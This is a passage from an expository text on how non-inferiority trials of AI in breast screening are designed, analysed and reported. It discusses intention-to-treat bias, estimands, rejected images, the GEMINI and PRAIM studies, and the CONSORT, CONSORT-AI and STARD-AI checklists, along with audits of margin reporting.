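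Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also reviewed 100 non-inferiority trials from five leading medical journals. Of these, 82 used intention to treat for the main analysis, and 38 reported that more than 10% of participants had not followed their allocated treatment.

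The bias can also make the AI look worse than it is when it works. If a software failure left some women in the AI group with only one reader and no AI, their results would be worse than those of either intended pathway.

### Why a per-protocol analysis is no cure

The traditional remedy is to do a per-protocol analysis, counting only the patients who received the procedure they were allocated. But these patients may differ between the groups, which undoes the randomisation.

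In a second invented example, half of the cancers are easy to see and half are difficult. Human readers find 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones, and the AI pathway's sensitivity is six percentage points lower for both. Radiologists use the AI for every easy case but only 40% of the difficult ones, which again makes 70% overall. A per-protocol analysis would drop the other difficult cases from the AI group but none from the control group. This would hide the six-point loss, because the AI pathway's sensitivity would be 75.4%, against 75% for the human readers. If radiologists instead used the AI for every difficult case and 40% of the easy ones, the analysis would show a loss of 12.4 points.

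The choice of which patients to count changed the result of TOPPS, a trial in patients with blood cancers that Morgan, White and colleagues (2025) reanalysed in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*. TOPPS tested whether doctors could wait for signs of bleeding before giving platelets. The non-inferiority margin was a 15-percentage-point increase in the proportion of patients who bled. By intention to treat, the increase was 8.4 points (90% interval 1.7 to 15.2), so the new policy narrowly failed to show non-inferiority. In the per-protocol analysis, the increase was 4.5 points (−3.0 to 12.0), which was enough to show it. The per-protocol exclusions had removed a much higher proportion of the patients who bled from the new-policy group than from the other group.

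Guidelines have often asked for both analyses because agreement between them is seen as reassuring. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found that only 17 of 114 trials planned both as the main analysis, while 49 planned intention to treat alone. Agreement offers less protection than it seems to, because both analyses can be wrong in the same direction. Mo and colleagues simulated a trial of shorter treatment for pneumonia in which a quarter of patients were not treated for the allocated duration. Both analyses showed non-inferiority with a margin of ten percentage points. After adjustment for disease severity and prescribing doctor, mortality was 11.4 percentage points higher with the shorter course (95% interval 3.2 to 19.5).

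That adjustment used inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to patients who followed the protocol but resemble those who did not. It works only if the researchers recorded whatever influenced whether the protocol was followed. AI trials have an advantage here because software can log who opened each image, when they opened it, and what score was on the screen.

### Stating the estimand

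Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses often give different results because they estimate different effects. The estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. *Handling intercurrent events and missing data in non-inferiority trials* lists its five parts as the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio) and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events occur after treatment starts and affect the outcome or what it means. In an AI trial, they include a server failure or a radiologist's decision to ignore the software.

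Researchers can treat such an event as part of the pathway (a treatment policy strategy) or ask what would have happened without it (a hypothetical strategy). Morgan and colleagues base the choice on whether the event would also happen in ordinary practice. If it would, it does not threaten the trial's validity. If it happens only because of the trial, they recommend the hypothetical strategy. If this is unclear, they suggest defining both estimands and ideally requiring non-inferiority on both.

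In the first example, 4.2 points is the right figure for a hospital whose radiologists will continue to use the AI for 70% of women, and 6 points is right for one that will use it for all women. Radiologists who avoid unfamiliar software during a trial may well rely on it a few years later, so a trial in which they often avoid it should report both figures.

### Images the software cannot read

AI systems routinely reject some images. Google's system, for example, does not process mammograms of women with breast implants or examinations with missing or additional views. Many studies exclude such images, although a screening service still has to handle them.

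The next table uses the first example again, with sensitivities of 80% for human readers and 74% for the AI on the images it can read. The AI now rejects 10% of images, and both pathways have a specificity of 95% on the rest.

| What researchers do with rejected images | Difference in sensitivity, in points | Difference in specificity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | −6.0 | 0 |
| Count the human readings that replace the AI | −5.4 | 0 |
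| Count them as recalls | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Count them as all clear | −13.4 | +0.5 |

The second row describes what patients would experience in a service that falls back on human readers. Excluding the images the software rejected gives a better idea of its own accuracy. A paper that reports only one of these figures should say which, and how many images were rejected.

GEMINI, a prospective evaluation in north-east Scotland, analysed 10,889 women, fewer than two-thirds of those eligible. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI did not receive the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The software could not read a further 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those that remained.

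The computer fault probably did little to bias the results. The researchers compared women affected by the fault with those who were not, and routine reading found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women in one group and 10.3 in the other. With only about 50 cancers among the affected women, this comparison could not rule out a difference of nearly a third, but there is no obvious reason why the fault would have affected women at higher or lower risk more often.

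The rejected images are more of a concern. The published rates imply that routine reading found about 15 cancers per 1,000 among women whose images the AI could not read, compared with 9.7 per 1,000 among the women in the analysis. The higher rate is based on fewer than 20 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that rejected images are otherwise typical.

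### What GEMINI's comparisons support

Every woman in GEMINI had ordinary double reading. The AI affected care only when it flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled, in which case senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. An extra check like this cannot reduce detection, so a non-inferiority test on detection would be pointless. The check raised recalls by 11.3% and readings by about 6%.

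The size of the gain depends on which women are counted. Eleven cancers amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women whose images the AI read, 0.9 if women with rejected images are included, and 0.6 if those affected by the computer fault are included too. A service that had fixed the fault could expect a gain of about 0.9 per 1,000.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated most of the 17 workflows they assessed. In the primary one, the AI replaces the second reader whenever neither it nor the first reader recommends recall, and the extra check stays in place. In the simulation, this workflow detected all 106 cancers that routine reading had found and the additional 11, left recalls almost unchanged (−0.8%) and cut human readings by up to 31%. The researchers used a 10% relative margin with a 90% interval, and the workflow was superior on detection.

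The extra detections are real, but the workload saving assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew a second reader might not check their work. Data on interval cancers will not be available until the women have had three years of follow-up. The study also cannot separate workflows with similar results, because the ten that combined the extra check with a reduced second reading each found between 7 and 11 additional cancers.

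### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI, so allocation was not random. The software tagged unsuspicious examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net prompted a second look. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer, and in 59% of the AI group only one did.

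Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for suspicious cases. The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

The relative margins were 10%, so detection could be at most 10% lower with AI and recalls at most 10% higher. The table compares the adjusted results with the recorded rates. The differences and intervals for the recorded rates are calculated from the published counts.

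| Per 1,000 women | AI | No AI | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% (0% to +16%) |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% (+13% to +19%) |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

Eisemann and colleagues declared AI-supported reading superior for detection and non-inferior for recalls. The recall finding depends entirely on the adjustment, because the unadjusted increase in recalls is wholly beyond the margin.

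To adjust, they estimated the probability that each examination would fall into the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group. This is sensible because some radiologists recall far more women than others and the habit of switching viewers was known. But it also changes the estimand, because the result applies mainly to radiologists who used both viewers and much less to those who almost always or almost never used the AI.

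Some selection bias may remain because the adjustment used only two categories, normal and not normal, and the second ranges from slightly to highly suspicious. Among examinations without the "normal" tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Differences between radiologists may explain this gap, in which case the adjustment would correct for it. Otherwise, the AI group started with more visible cancers.

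The researchers checked for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should show no effect. They estimated an effect of 0.8% and concluded that no bias remained, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of nearly 10% in either direction is still possible. It is more reassuring that the detection result did not change when they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round.

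The safety net gives a rough check on the size of the benefit. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting its alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The other reader would have caught some of these anyway, so the alerts probably added less than 0.8 per 1,000, compared with the adjusted gain of 1.0. The rest of the gain could come from better concentration on the untagged examinations or from selection bias that the adjustment did not remove. PRAIM is good evidence that AI did not cause a substantial loss of detection, but weaker evidence for the 17.6% gain and the recall result.

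### A result belongs to one version

During PRAIM the company updated its software ten times and the underlying AI models three times. The result is therefore an average over several versions, as it would be in ordinary use. Most trials test one version, which may be out of date by the time the results appear.

MASAI, the Swedish triage trial, used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final report. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations and counted how many received the top risk score of 10, which in MASAI led to a second human reading.

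| Examinations scoring 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better overall. It gave the top score to 4.9 percentage points more of the two kinds of cancer combined (95% interval 2.7 to 7.1, by the method for paired data described earlier). The total for interval cancers barely changed, because 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −7.2 to +6.2 points, so the new version would fail a non-inferiority test against the old one with a five-point margin on interval cancers, which were MASAI's main outcome.

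Larsen and colleagues could not tell how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Many of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily would now receive the highest score, which might make such recalls harder to avoid. A comparison on stored images covers only the software's part of the pathway.

This suggests a rule for when an update needs a new trial. If the updated software does the same job, shows readers the same kind of output and flags about as many images, a paired comparison on recent images with known outcomes should usually be enough, provided it includes interval cancers. If the update changes what people do, for instance by clearing images that a radiologist used to read or by adding marks to the screen, the old trial no longer applies. An update that flags many more women falls in between, and a short prospective study of recalls may be enough. Kelly and colleagues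 call for regulatory frameworks with predetermined change control plans, in which a company and its regulator agree in advance which changes are allowed and how to test them.

### Thresholds that do not travel

The same software version can behave differently at another hospital or in another year. In the London deployment described earlier, which covered 12 screening sites, Kelly and colleagues had to raise the threshold of Google's system to bring the AI's recall rate to no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold narrowly met this target at one service, but at the other the AI still recalled 10% of women, compared with 4.7% for the first reader.

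Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, and the mix of women varied from week to week.

A team can correct a recall rate within weeks by raising the threshold, but the effect on sensitivity takes longer to measure because there are so few cancers (only 73 in the whole deployment). Non-inferior sensitivity at the old, lower threshold does not by itself show that sensitivity is non-inferior at the new one.

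GEMINI had a milder version of the same problem. The software company advised recalibrating before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the team used thresholds based on older data from the same centre. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the older data. The centre also postponed changes to its X-ray machines during the study, which made the results easier to interpret but less representative of ordinary practice.

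Investigators can reduce the problem by specifying in the protocol how to set thresholds, when to review them and what would trigger a change. The trial then tests the software together with its calibration procedure, and other hospitals can follow the same procedure.

### Losses hidden in the average

An AI system can also meet the margin on average while failing one group of patients. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 cancers, 150 of them in women from a minority group, and human readers find 80% of the cancers in both the minority and the majority. If the AI finds 81% in the majority and 70% in the minority, its overall sensitivity is 79.4%. The overall loss is less than one percentage point, well within a five-point margin, but the loss in the minority group is ten points.

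Testing each subgroup separately rarely settles whether the AI is non-inferior in that group. In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective study of 115,973 women, two subgroups failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity, which used a five-point margin. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI was 7 percentage points more sensitive than the first reader, but the confidence interval ran from −10.3 to +24.4. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points less sensitive (−16.0 to 0.0), a difference of one cancer out of the 21 in that group.

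Kelly and colleagues reasonably attribute both failures to small numbers. Small numbers also make the lack of any clear disparity elsewhere weak evidence that none exists. Like Warren and colleagues' study, theirs left out women with no later screen to confirm that they were free of cancer. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women.

Even PRAIM, with four times as many women, did not meet the 10% margin in every subgroup. Detection met it in all six subgroups by age, breast density and screening round. But among women aged 60 to 69, recalls rose by an estimated 4.1%, with an interval up to 11.9%, just past the margin.

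No single trial can recruit enough people from smaller groups to test a margin in each one. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a five-point margin in a subgroup takes at least 10,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 1% of their sample, so a study would have to screen about a million women to test that margin in this group alone.

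## What the CONSORT extension requires

Readers of a trial report can judge its margin, comparator or excluded images only if the report describes them. CONSORT lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and an extension adds the details that non-inferiority and equivalence trials need. The extension was written with treatments in mind, so researchers who compare AI with human readers have to adapt several of its items.

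### The 2006 extension and its successors

CONSORT first appeared in 1996. In 2006, *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* extended it to these designs because published reports of them were often inadequate. *Information to Include When Reporting a Noninferiority or Equivalence Randomized Trial* (Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues, 2012) revised the extension to match CONSORT 2010. The revision also took account of a 2008 checklist for abstracts, according to *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) from the EQUATOR Network, an international organisation that catalogues reporting guidelines.

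Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published a new 30-item checklist in *CONSORT 2025 statement* and told authors to stop using the 2010 version. They plan to update the extensions to match and recommend using the existing ones until then. Authors therefore have to combine the 2025 checklist with an extension written for the 2010 version, and the item numbers no longer match. For example, item 12a covers statistical methods in the extension but participant eligibility in CONSORT 2025.

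The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* lists a replacement for the current CONSORT extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, along with a new extension for the same trials to SPIRIT, the companion guideline for trial protocols. Both were registered in 2025. The SPIRIT extension would be useful because researchers set the margin in the protocol, often years before they write the report.

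Under item 9 of CONSORT 2025, authors must state whether the trial tests superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, which the 2010 checklist did not require. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that authors should also state this in the abstract, and should explain their choice if the design is unusual. But none of the 30 items mentions a margin, so authors still need the 2012 extension.

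### The twelve items that the extension changes

The table gives each item's number in the 2012 extension, with the matching CONSORT 2025 number in brackets. The matches follow the comparison published with the *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The last column is an interpretation, because the extension does not mention AI.

| Item | What authors should report | With AI and human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Title, 1a (1a) | That this is a randomised non-inferiority trial | Use the term only if the trial had a margin |
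| Abstract, 1b (1b) | The hypothesis, the margin, the result in relation to it, and which outcomes test non-inferiority or superiority | Print the margin beside the confidence interval, and say what each p-value tests |
| Background, 2a (6) | Why a non-inferiority design makes sense | Name the expected benefit, such as hours of reading saved |
| Objectives, 2b (7) | The hypothesis, the margin and the reason for choosing it | Convert the margin into missed cancers or extra recalls per 1,000 people |
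| Participants, 4a (12a) | Whether they resemble the patients in trials that established the comparator's benefit | Compare their age, cancer rate and screening history with those of the people the service normally screens |
| Interventions, 5 (13) | Whether the comparator matches the one in those trials | Describe the readers' number and experience, the earlier images they could see and the rules for arbitration |
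| Outcomes, 6a (14) | Which outcomes test non-inferiority and which superiority, and whether they match those in earlier trials | State the reference standard and the length of follow-up |
| Sample size, 7a (16a) | Whether the calculation used a non-inferiority criterion, and with what margin | Give the assumed true difference between AI and readers |
| Interim analyses, 7b (16b) | Which outcomes they cover, and whether they relate to the non-inferiority hypothesis | Say whether an early look at detection could stop a trial whose main outcome is interval cancers |
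| Statistical methods, 12a (21a) | Whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided | Give the confidence level as well |
| Results, 17a (26) | Ideally, a figure showing the interval and the margin | Plot missed disease and false alarms separately |
| Interpretation, 22 (29) | What the result means for the non-inferiority hypothesis, with a justification for any switch to superiority | Do not let a gain in detection stand in for a failed test on recalls |

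Piaggio and colleagues wrote the checklist for non-inferiority trials, but they note that the same issues apply to equivalence trials, where researchers would need to justify the margin in each direction.

Some of these items would have prevented confusion in the trials described earlier. Under the abstract checklist, for example, the "p=0.41" in MASAI's abstract would have been labelled as a test for any difference. The type of interval also matters, because a 90% interval would have lowered the upper end of MASAI's result from 1.18 to 1.13, meeting a 15% margin as well as the 20% one.

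A correct title is weak evidence of a study's quality. The full title of the 2023 MASAI report identifies it as a non-inferiority study, but so does the title of the study with 204 radiologists, which had no non-inferiority margin.

### When no earlier trial exists

Items 4a, 5 and 6a are the hardest to apply to AI because they depend on earlier trials that established the comparator's benefit. A drug company can compare its patients and doses with those in earlier placebo-controlled trials, but researchers who test AI against human readers have no such trials.

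If a trial cannot directly answer the CONSORT extension's items about the comparator, its report should say so and give the nearest evidence, usually the service's own records. For example, if two radiologists normally find 6 cancers per 1,000 women and recall 40, the report can state whether the control group had similar rates. It should also describe any differences in working conditions, such as missing patient histories. Marking these items "not applicable" would leave out information readers need to judge whether the comparator was weak.

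CONSORT 2025 adds two useful items to the older checklist. Trial reports should state the eligibility criteria for the people who deliver the intervention (item 12b) and describe who actually delivered it (item 24a). The expanded checklist mentions professional qualifications, years in practice and training. These items were presumably meant for surgeons and physiotherapists, but in an AI trial they cover the radiologists in both groups.

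### Good wording from drug trials

*Ensayos aleatorizados de no inferioridad y de equivalencia* (Ciapponi, 2013) reproduces the 2012 checklist in Spanish, with examples of reporting for many of the changed items. In one example, from a trial of capecitabine for rectal cancer, the rationale is that patients take the drug by mouth as outpatients, so non-inferiority would be enough to give it the better balance of risk and benefit. Shorter reading time can justify an AI trial in the same way, but the report should state this saving and the trial should preferably measure it.

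Another example is a trial comparing two treatments to prevent strokes. The investigators planned to test non-inferiority first and, if they showed it, to test superiority. Stating this order in advance justifies the switch to superiority, as item 22 requires.

The same stroke trial has a good sample-size statement. With 1,715 recurrent strokes, it had 82% power to reject inferiority, assuming that the new treatment reduced the risk by 6.5%. The assumed effect is easy to leave out, and Lång and colleagues did so for MASAI but still satisfied item 7a of the extension. Item 16a of CONSORT 2025 is stricter because it covers all the assumptions behind the calculation.

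### Who counts in the analysis

The extension adds nothing to item 16, on the numbers analysed. Trial reports only have to follow the CONSORT 2010 wording and state how many participants each analysis included and whether it kept them in their original groups. This gap is surprising for non-inferiority trials, where the choice between intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis can change the conclusion.

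CONSORT 2025 partly fills this gap. Authors must define who each analysis includes and in which group (item 21b), explain how they handled missing data (21c) and describe how the intervention was delivered in practice (24a). In an AI trial, the description of delivery should include how often radiologists switched the software off or read without it.

The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also says that trialists should report estimands if they used the estimand framework to design or analyse the trial. Those who did not use it need not define an estimand, so a fully compliant report may still leave it unclear whether the result describes the AI as radiologists actually used it or as it would perform if they used it every time.

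### What CONSORT-AI adds

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items for randomised trials of AI to the CONSORT checklist. They deal mainly with the software and how people use it, and none covers margins.

Authors must identify the version of the algorithm and say whether and how others can access it. A single version number may not be enough, as shown by PRAIM, a non-randomised study that had ten software updates. Authors should also list any updates during the trial, which CONSORT 2025 would treat as important changes under item 10. The checklist has no separate item for the operating point, but authors can report it under the item on the AI's output.

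Several items concern the input, which here means the images. Authors must give the inclusion criteria for images as well as for people, explain how staff acquired and selected the images, and state what happened to those that were poor or missing. A report on GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation, that described only the eligible women would have left out the images that never reached the AI and those the AI could not read.

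Authors must report two aspects of human-AI interaction: whether people helped to prepare the input and what expertise this took, and how the output contributed to decisions. "AI-supported reading" could describe several arrangements, so in a screening trial they must specify whether radiologists saw the AI's score before or after forming their own opinion, whether they could overrule it, and what the arbitrators saw.

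The item on error analysis requires authors to report any analysis of the AI's mistakes and how they identified those mistakes, or to justify not doing an analysis. Such an analysis is especially useful after a non-inferior result, because a hospital can act on knowing that the AI tends to miss, for example, faint distortions in dense breasts.

CONSORT-AI also follows the numbering of CONSORT 2010. Hopewell and colleagues do not name it among their examples of extensions to be aligned with the 2025 version, and the EQUATOR Network's summary list of guidelines under development includes no revision of it. A randomised non-inferiority trial of AI therefore needs CONSORT 2025 and two extension checklists, for non-inferiority trials and for AI, that still use the 2010 numbering.

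### An invented trial, reported well and badly

Suppose a screening service randomly assigns 240,000 women to two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, one radiologist reads it, with AI as the second reader. Human arbitrators settle disagreements in both groups. The trial succeeds only if the AI pathway is non-inferior on both cancer detection and recalls.

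| Item | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "One radiologist with AI versus two radiologists in breast screening: a randomised non-inferiority trial" | "AI matches radiologists in breast screening" |
| Reason for the design | "We expected AI to replace most second readings, and recorded all reading and arbitration time to measure the saving." | "AI could transform breast screening." |
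| Margin for detection | "We would accept a loss of up to 5% of detected cancers, or 0.3 per 1,000 women. In our service the second reader adds 0.5 per 1,000, and a panel of patients and radiologists judged a loss above 0.3 unacceptable." | "We used a 5% margin, in line with previous studies." |
| Margin for recalls | "The same panel would accept up to 3 extra recalls per 1,000 women." | "Recall rates were a secondary outcome." |
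| Comparator | "All 31 radiologists had at least two years' screening experience and could see earlier mammograms. They detected 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, against 6.1 in routine practice." | "Experienced radiologists read the images." |
| Software | "We used version 3.2 with a threshold of 62, and changed neither during the trial." | "We used a commercial deep learning system." |
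| Sample size | "The trial had 81% power for detection if AI truly raised it by 10%, but only 16% if AI made no difference." | "The sample size gave 80% power." |
| Numbers analysed | "We analysed all women in their allocated groups. In the AI group, a second radiologist read the 8% of examinations that the software rejected." | "We excluded examinations that the AI could not process." |
| Result for detection | "AI detected 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading 6.0, a ratio of 1.08 (two-sided 95% interval 0.98 to 1.20; margin 0.95)." | "Detection did not differ significantly (p = 0.12)." |
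| Result for recalls | "AI led to 1.0 more recall per 1,000 women (two-sided 95% interval −0.6 to 2.6; margin 3)." | "Recall rates were similar." |
| Conclusion | "The AI pathway was non-inferior on detection and recalls. The trial did not show that it finds more cancers." | "AI finds 8% more cancers and is ready for routine use." |

The 5% in the inadequate sentence about the margin could mean 5% of detected cancers or five percentage points of sensitivity, which can be a much larger loss. An author could cite "in line with previous studies" as meeting item 2b, because it is a reason, though a weak one.

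The adequate sentence about sample size shows how much the trial depended on the AI being better than a second radiologist, which the bare statement "80% power" does not. With no true difference between them, the trial would have needed about 990,000 women in each group for 80% power, almost as many in total as Britain screens in a year.

Both conclusions describe the same results, but the inadequate one treats the best estimate of 8% as established, although the interval is compatible with no difference, and it omits the recalls. It also makes a recommendation that depends on costs and local conditions, which the trial did not measure.

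### Choosing a guideline for each design

The extension covers only randomised trials, but many "non-inferior" results for AI come from non-randomised studies. These are usually diagnostic accuracy studies, which have their own guideline, STARD. Its current general version dates from 2015. STARD-AI, published in 2025, keeps the 2015 items and has 18 new or modified ones covering the datasets, the AI and how researchers evaluated it, and algorithmic bias and fairness.

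| Design | Example | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with two groups | MASAI | CONSORT 2025, the non-inferiority extension and CONSORT-AI |
| Trial that randomises clinic days among three groups | EDITH | The same, plus the extensions for cluster and multi-arm trials |
| Prospective paired study | ScreenTrustCAD | STARD-AI |
| Retrospective accuracy or reader study | Google's NHS study, PANORAMA | STARD-AI |
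| Comparison of groups without randomisation | PRAIM | STROBE, the guideline for observational studies |

EDITH's report will fall under CONSORT 2025 and at least four extensions. The investigators will need to reconcile overlapping items on the margin, the grouping of women by clinic day, the multiple comparisons and the software. Authors may complete the combined checklist mechanically because it is so long.

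Paired studies can be confused with "within-person" trials, which have their own CONSORT extension. Within-person trials randomise parts of one person's body, for example by assigning a different drug to each eye. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI and radiologists read the same images of every woman, and nothing was randomised. Readers cannot tell which guideline applies just from the word "trial" in a paper's title.

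Neither STARD 2015 nor STARD-AI has an item that requires a non-inferiority margin. The nearest items cover the study's hypotheses, the methods for comparing accuracy, and the intended sample size and how researchers determined it. A careful author would state and justify the margin under these items, but an author could also complete all of them without giving a margin and call the AI "comparable" to radiologists because p was above 0.05.

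Unlike the non-inferiority extension, STARD requires authors to report why they chose the reference standard, whether they set the threshold in advance, and how they handled indeterminate results. Each of these choices can determine whether an AI system meets its margin.

An accuracy study that claims non-inferiority should follow STARD-AI and borrow from the CONSORT extension. It should at least add the margin with its rationale (item 2b), the sample-size criterion (7a), the type of interval (12a), and an interpretation against the margin (22). The logic of the test is the same with or without randomisation, and reporting these items would take only a few extra sentences. Journals could require them without waiting for another guideline.

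### What no checklist secures

A report can satisfy every item in the extension and still describe a bad trial. Suppose an AI system finds 72% of cancers. Researchers compare it with first-year trainees, who find 74%, and choose a margin of ten percentage points because an earlier study used it. They report all this, recruit enough patients, plot the confidence interval against the margin and correctly conclude that the AI is non-inferior to trainees. But if specialists normally do this work and find 84%, the result gives a hospital no good reason to buy the software, because replacing specialists with it would lower sensitivity by 12 percentage points.

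Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT 2025 to assess a trial's quality, and say that it contains no recommendations on how to design, conduct or analyse one. Several items in the non-inferiority extension likewise require authors only to report whether they did something, such as using the same comparator as earlier trials, so an author who reports that they did not has still complied. The form that authors submit to a journal has columns for the page, line and paragraph where each item appears, so an editor can easily check that a justification exists without considering whether it is good.

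One of Ciapponi's examples, an equivalence trial of medical abortion that compared doctors with mid-level health workers, shows how little may count as a justification for a margin. The trial used a margin of five percentage points in either direction, which the investigators said they had based on clinically and statistically important differences, ethics, cost and feasibility. These are reasonable considerations, but readers cannot tell how they led to five points rather than three or eight. The vagueness did no harm in this trial because the interval for the difference, −0.53 to 3.02 points, would have met a margin of just over three. An AI study with a result closer to its margin would need a better explanation.

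In slides for a 2026 conference session, Patrick Phillips calls the margin "essentially arbitrary" and, in practice, the largest loss of efficacy that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. This isn't true of every trial. EDITH's investigators consulted patients about their recall limit, and when AI replaces the second reader, that reader's contribution provides an upper bound on the margin. But authors may still give a clinical reason for a margin that they chose mainly because a tighter one would have cost too much.

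A checklist also cannot prove that researchers chose the margin before they saw the results. CONSORT 2025 makes this easier to check than the 2010 version did, because authors must now give the registration date and say where readers can find the statistical analysis plan. Readers still have to compare those documents with the paper. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends access to the protocol that the steering committee approved before anyone entered the trial, along with any later changes and their timing. An early registration date offers less protection in a retrospective imaging study, because the images and diagnoses already exist and the researchers may have seen some results.

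The reporting rules also don't require investigators to test the benefit that justified a non-inferiority design. Phillips complains that trials rarely include a treatment's supposed benefits in the primary outcome. Investigators can meet item 2a by saying that AI will relieve overworked radiologists, then report only sensitivity and recalls. If arbitration takes up the time that the AI saves, a hospital may accept a possible loss of accuracy without saving any time overall.

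## How often trials report what the extension asks for

Nearly all published non-inferiority trials state their margin, but many give no reason for it. These findings come from audits, in which reviewers check trial reports against items like those in the CONSORT extension. Most audits cover trials of treatments, and some excluded diagnostic trials, so their figures are only a rough guide to trials of AI diagnostics.

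### Margins stated and margins justified

*Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* (Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues, 2012) covered 209 reports from 2009, of which 42 described equivalence trials. *Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) covered 168 trials in seven leading general medical journals. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) compared trials from 2014 and 2019 in journals of every kind. Totton and colleagues reviewed publicly funded UK trials, many still running, using registries and protocols as well as published papers.

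| Trials audited | State the margin | Justify it | Use both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All journals, 2009 (209 trials) | 94% | 24% | 42% |
| Seven leading journals, 2010–15 (168) | 98% | 46% | No separate figure |
| All journals, 2014 (316) | 94% | 37% | 43% |
| All journals, 2019 (507) | 95% | 57% | 32% |
| UK publicly funded, to January 2022 (114) | 89% | 54% | 15%, as the main analysis |

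The UK figures are low partly because some trials had published too little to judge. Of the 86 trials that had published enough, 72% gave a reason for their margin.

Some trial reports barely justify their margin. Rehal and colleagues counted any attempt at a justification. The most common kind, found in 32 of their 168 trials, was a clinical judgement with no sign that the investigators had consulted outside experts. In some reports, the only justification was that the margin was "deemed appropriate". Only 13 trials derived the margin from the comparator's effect in earlier trials, as drug regulators recommend. In the UK sample, 58 trials had a margin for a difference in proportions, with a median of 8 percentage points and a maximum of 37.

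Sengul and colleagues found that one trial in 2014 used patients' values to justify its margin, compared with 105 in 2019. This increase accounts for almost all of the rise in justified margins between those years.

### Analysis populations and intervals

Reporting only one analysis is not necessarily a fault, since intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses can both mislead. It is worse not to say which one the trial used. According to Sengul and colleagues, the share of trials that left this out rose from 8% in 2014 to 29% in 2019. (Their abstract and results disagree about how many trials used both analyses in 2019, giving 36% and 32%, but both figures are lower than in 2014.)

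Even naming the analysis may not tell readers who was included, so stating whom the researchers excluded is more useful than the label. Rehal and colleagues found the definition "all patients randomised who received at least one dose of treatment" under four labels: intention-to-treat, modified intention-to-treat, per-protocol and as-treated. AI trials could easily use as many labels for "all women whose images the software read".

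In 43% of the trials Rehal reviewed, the confidence level did not match the significance level in the sample-size calculation, or the report gave too little information to tell. Of the 98 reports with p-values, 29 gave one from a superiority test, as MASAI's abstract does. Totton and colleagues found that only 37 of the 114 UK trials stated the true difference assumed in the sample-size calculation, and in 30 of those it was zero.

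### Whether the extension has helped

Schiller and colleagues compared their 2009 reports with an earlier audit of 162 reports from 2003 and 2004, before the first version of the extension. The share that justified the margin rose by 4 percentage points (confidence interval −4.5 to 12.5). The share that met all four basic criteria (a stated margin, a sample size based on it, a confidence interval, and both analyses) rose by 14 points. But fewer reports identified the design in the title or abstract.

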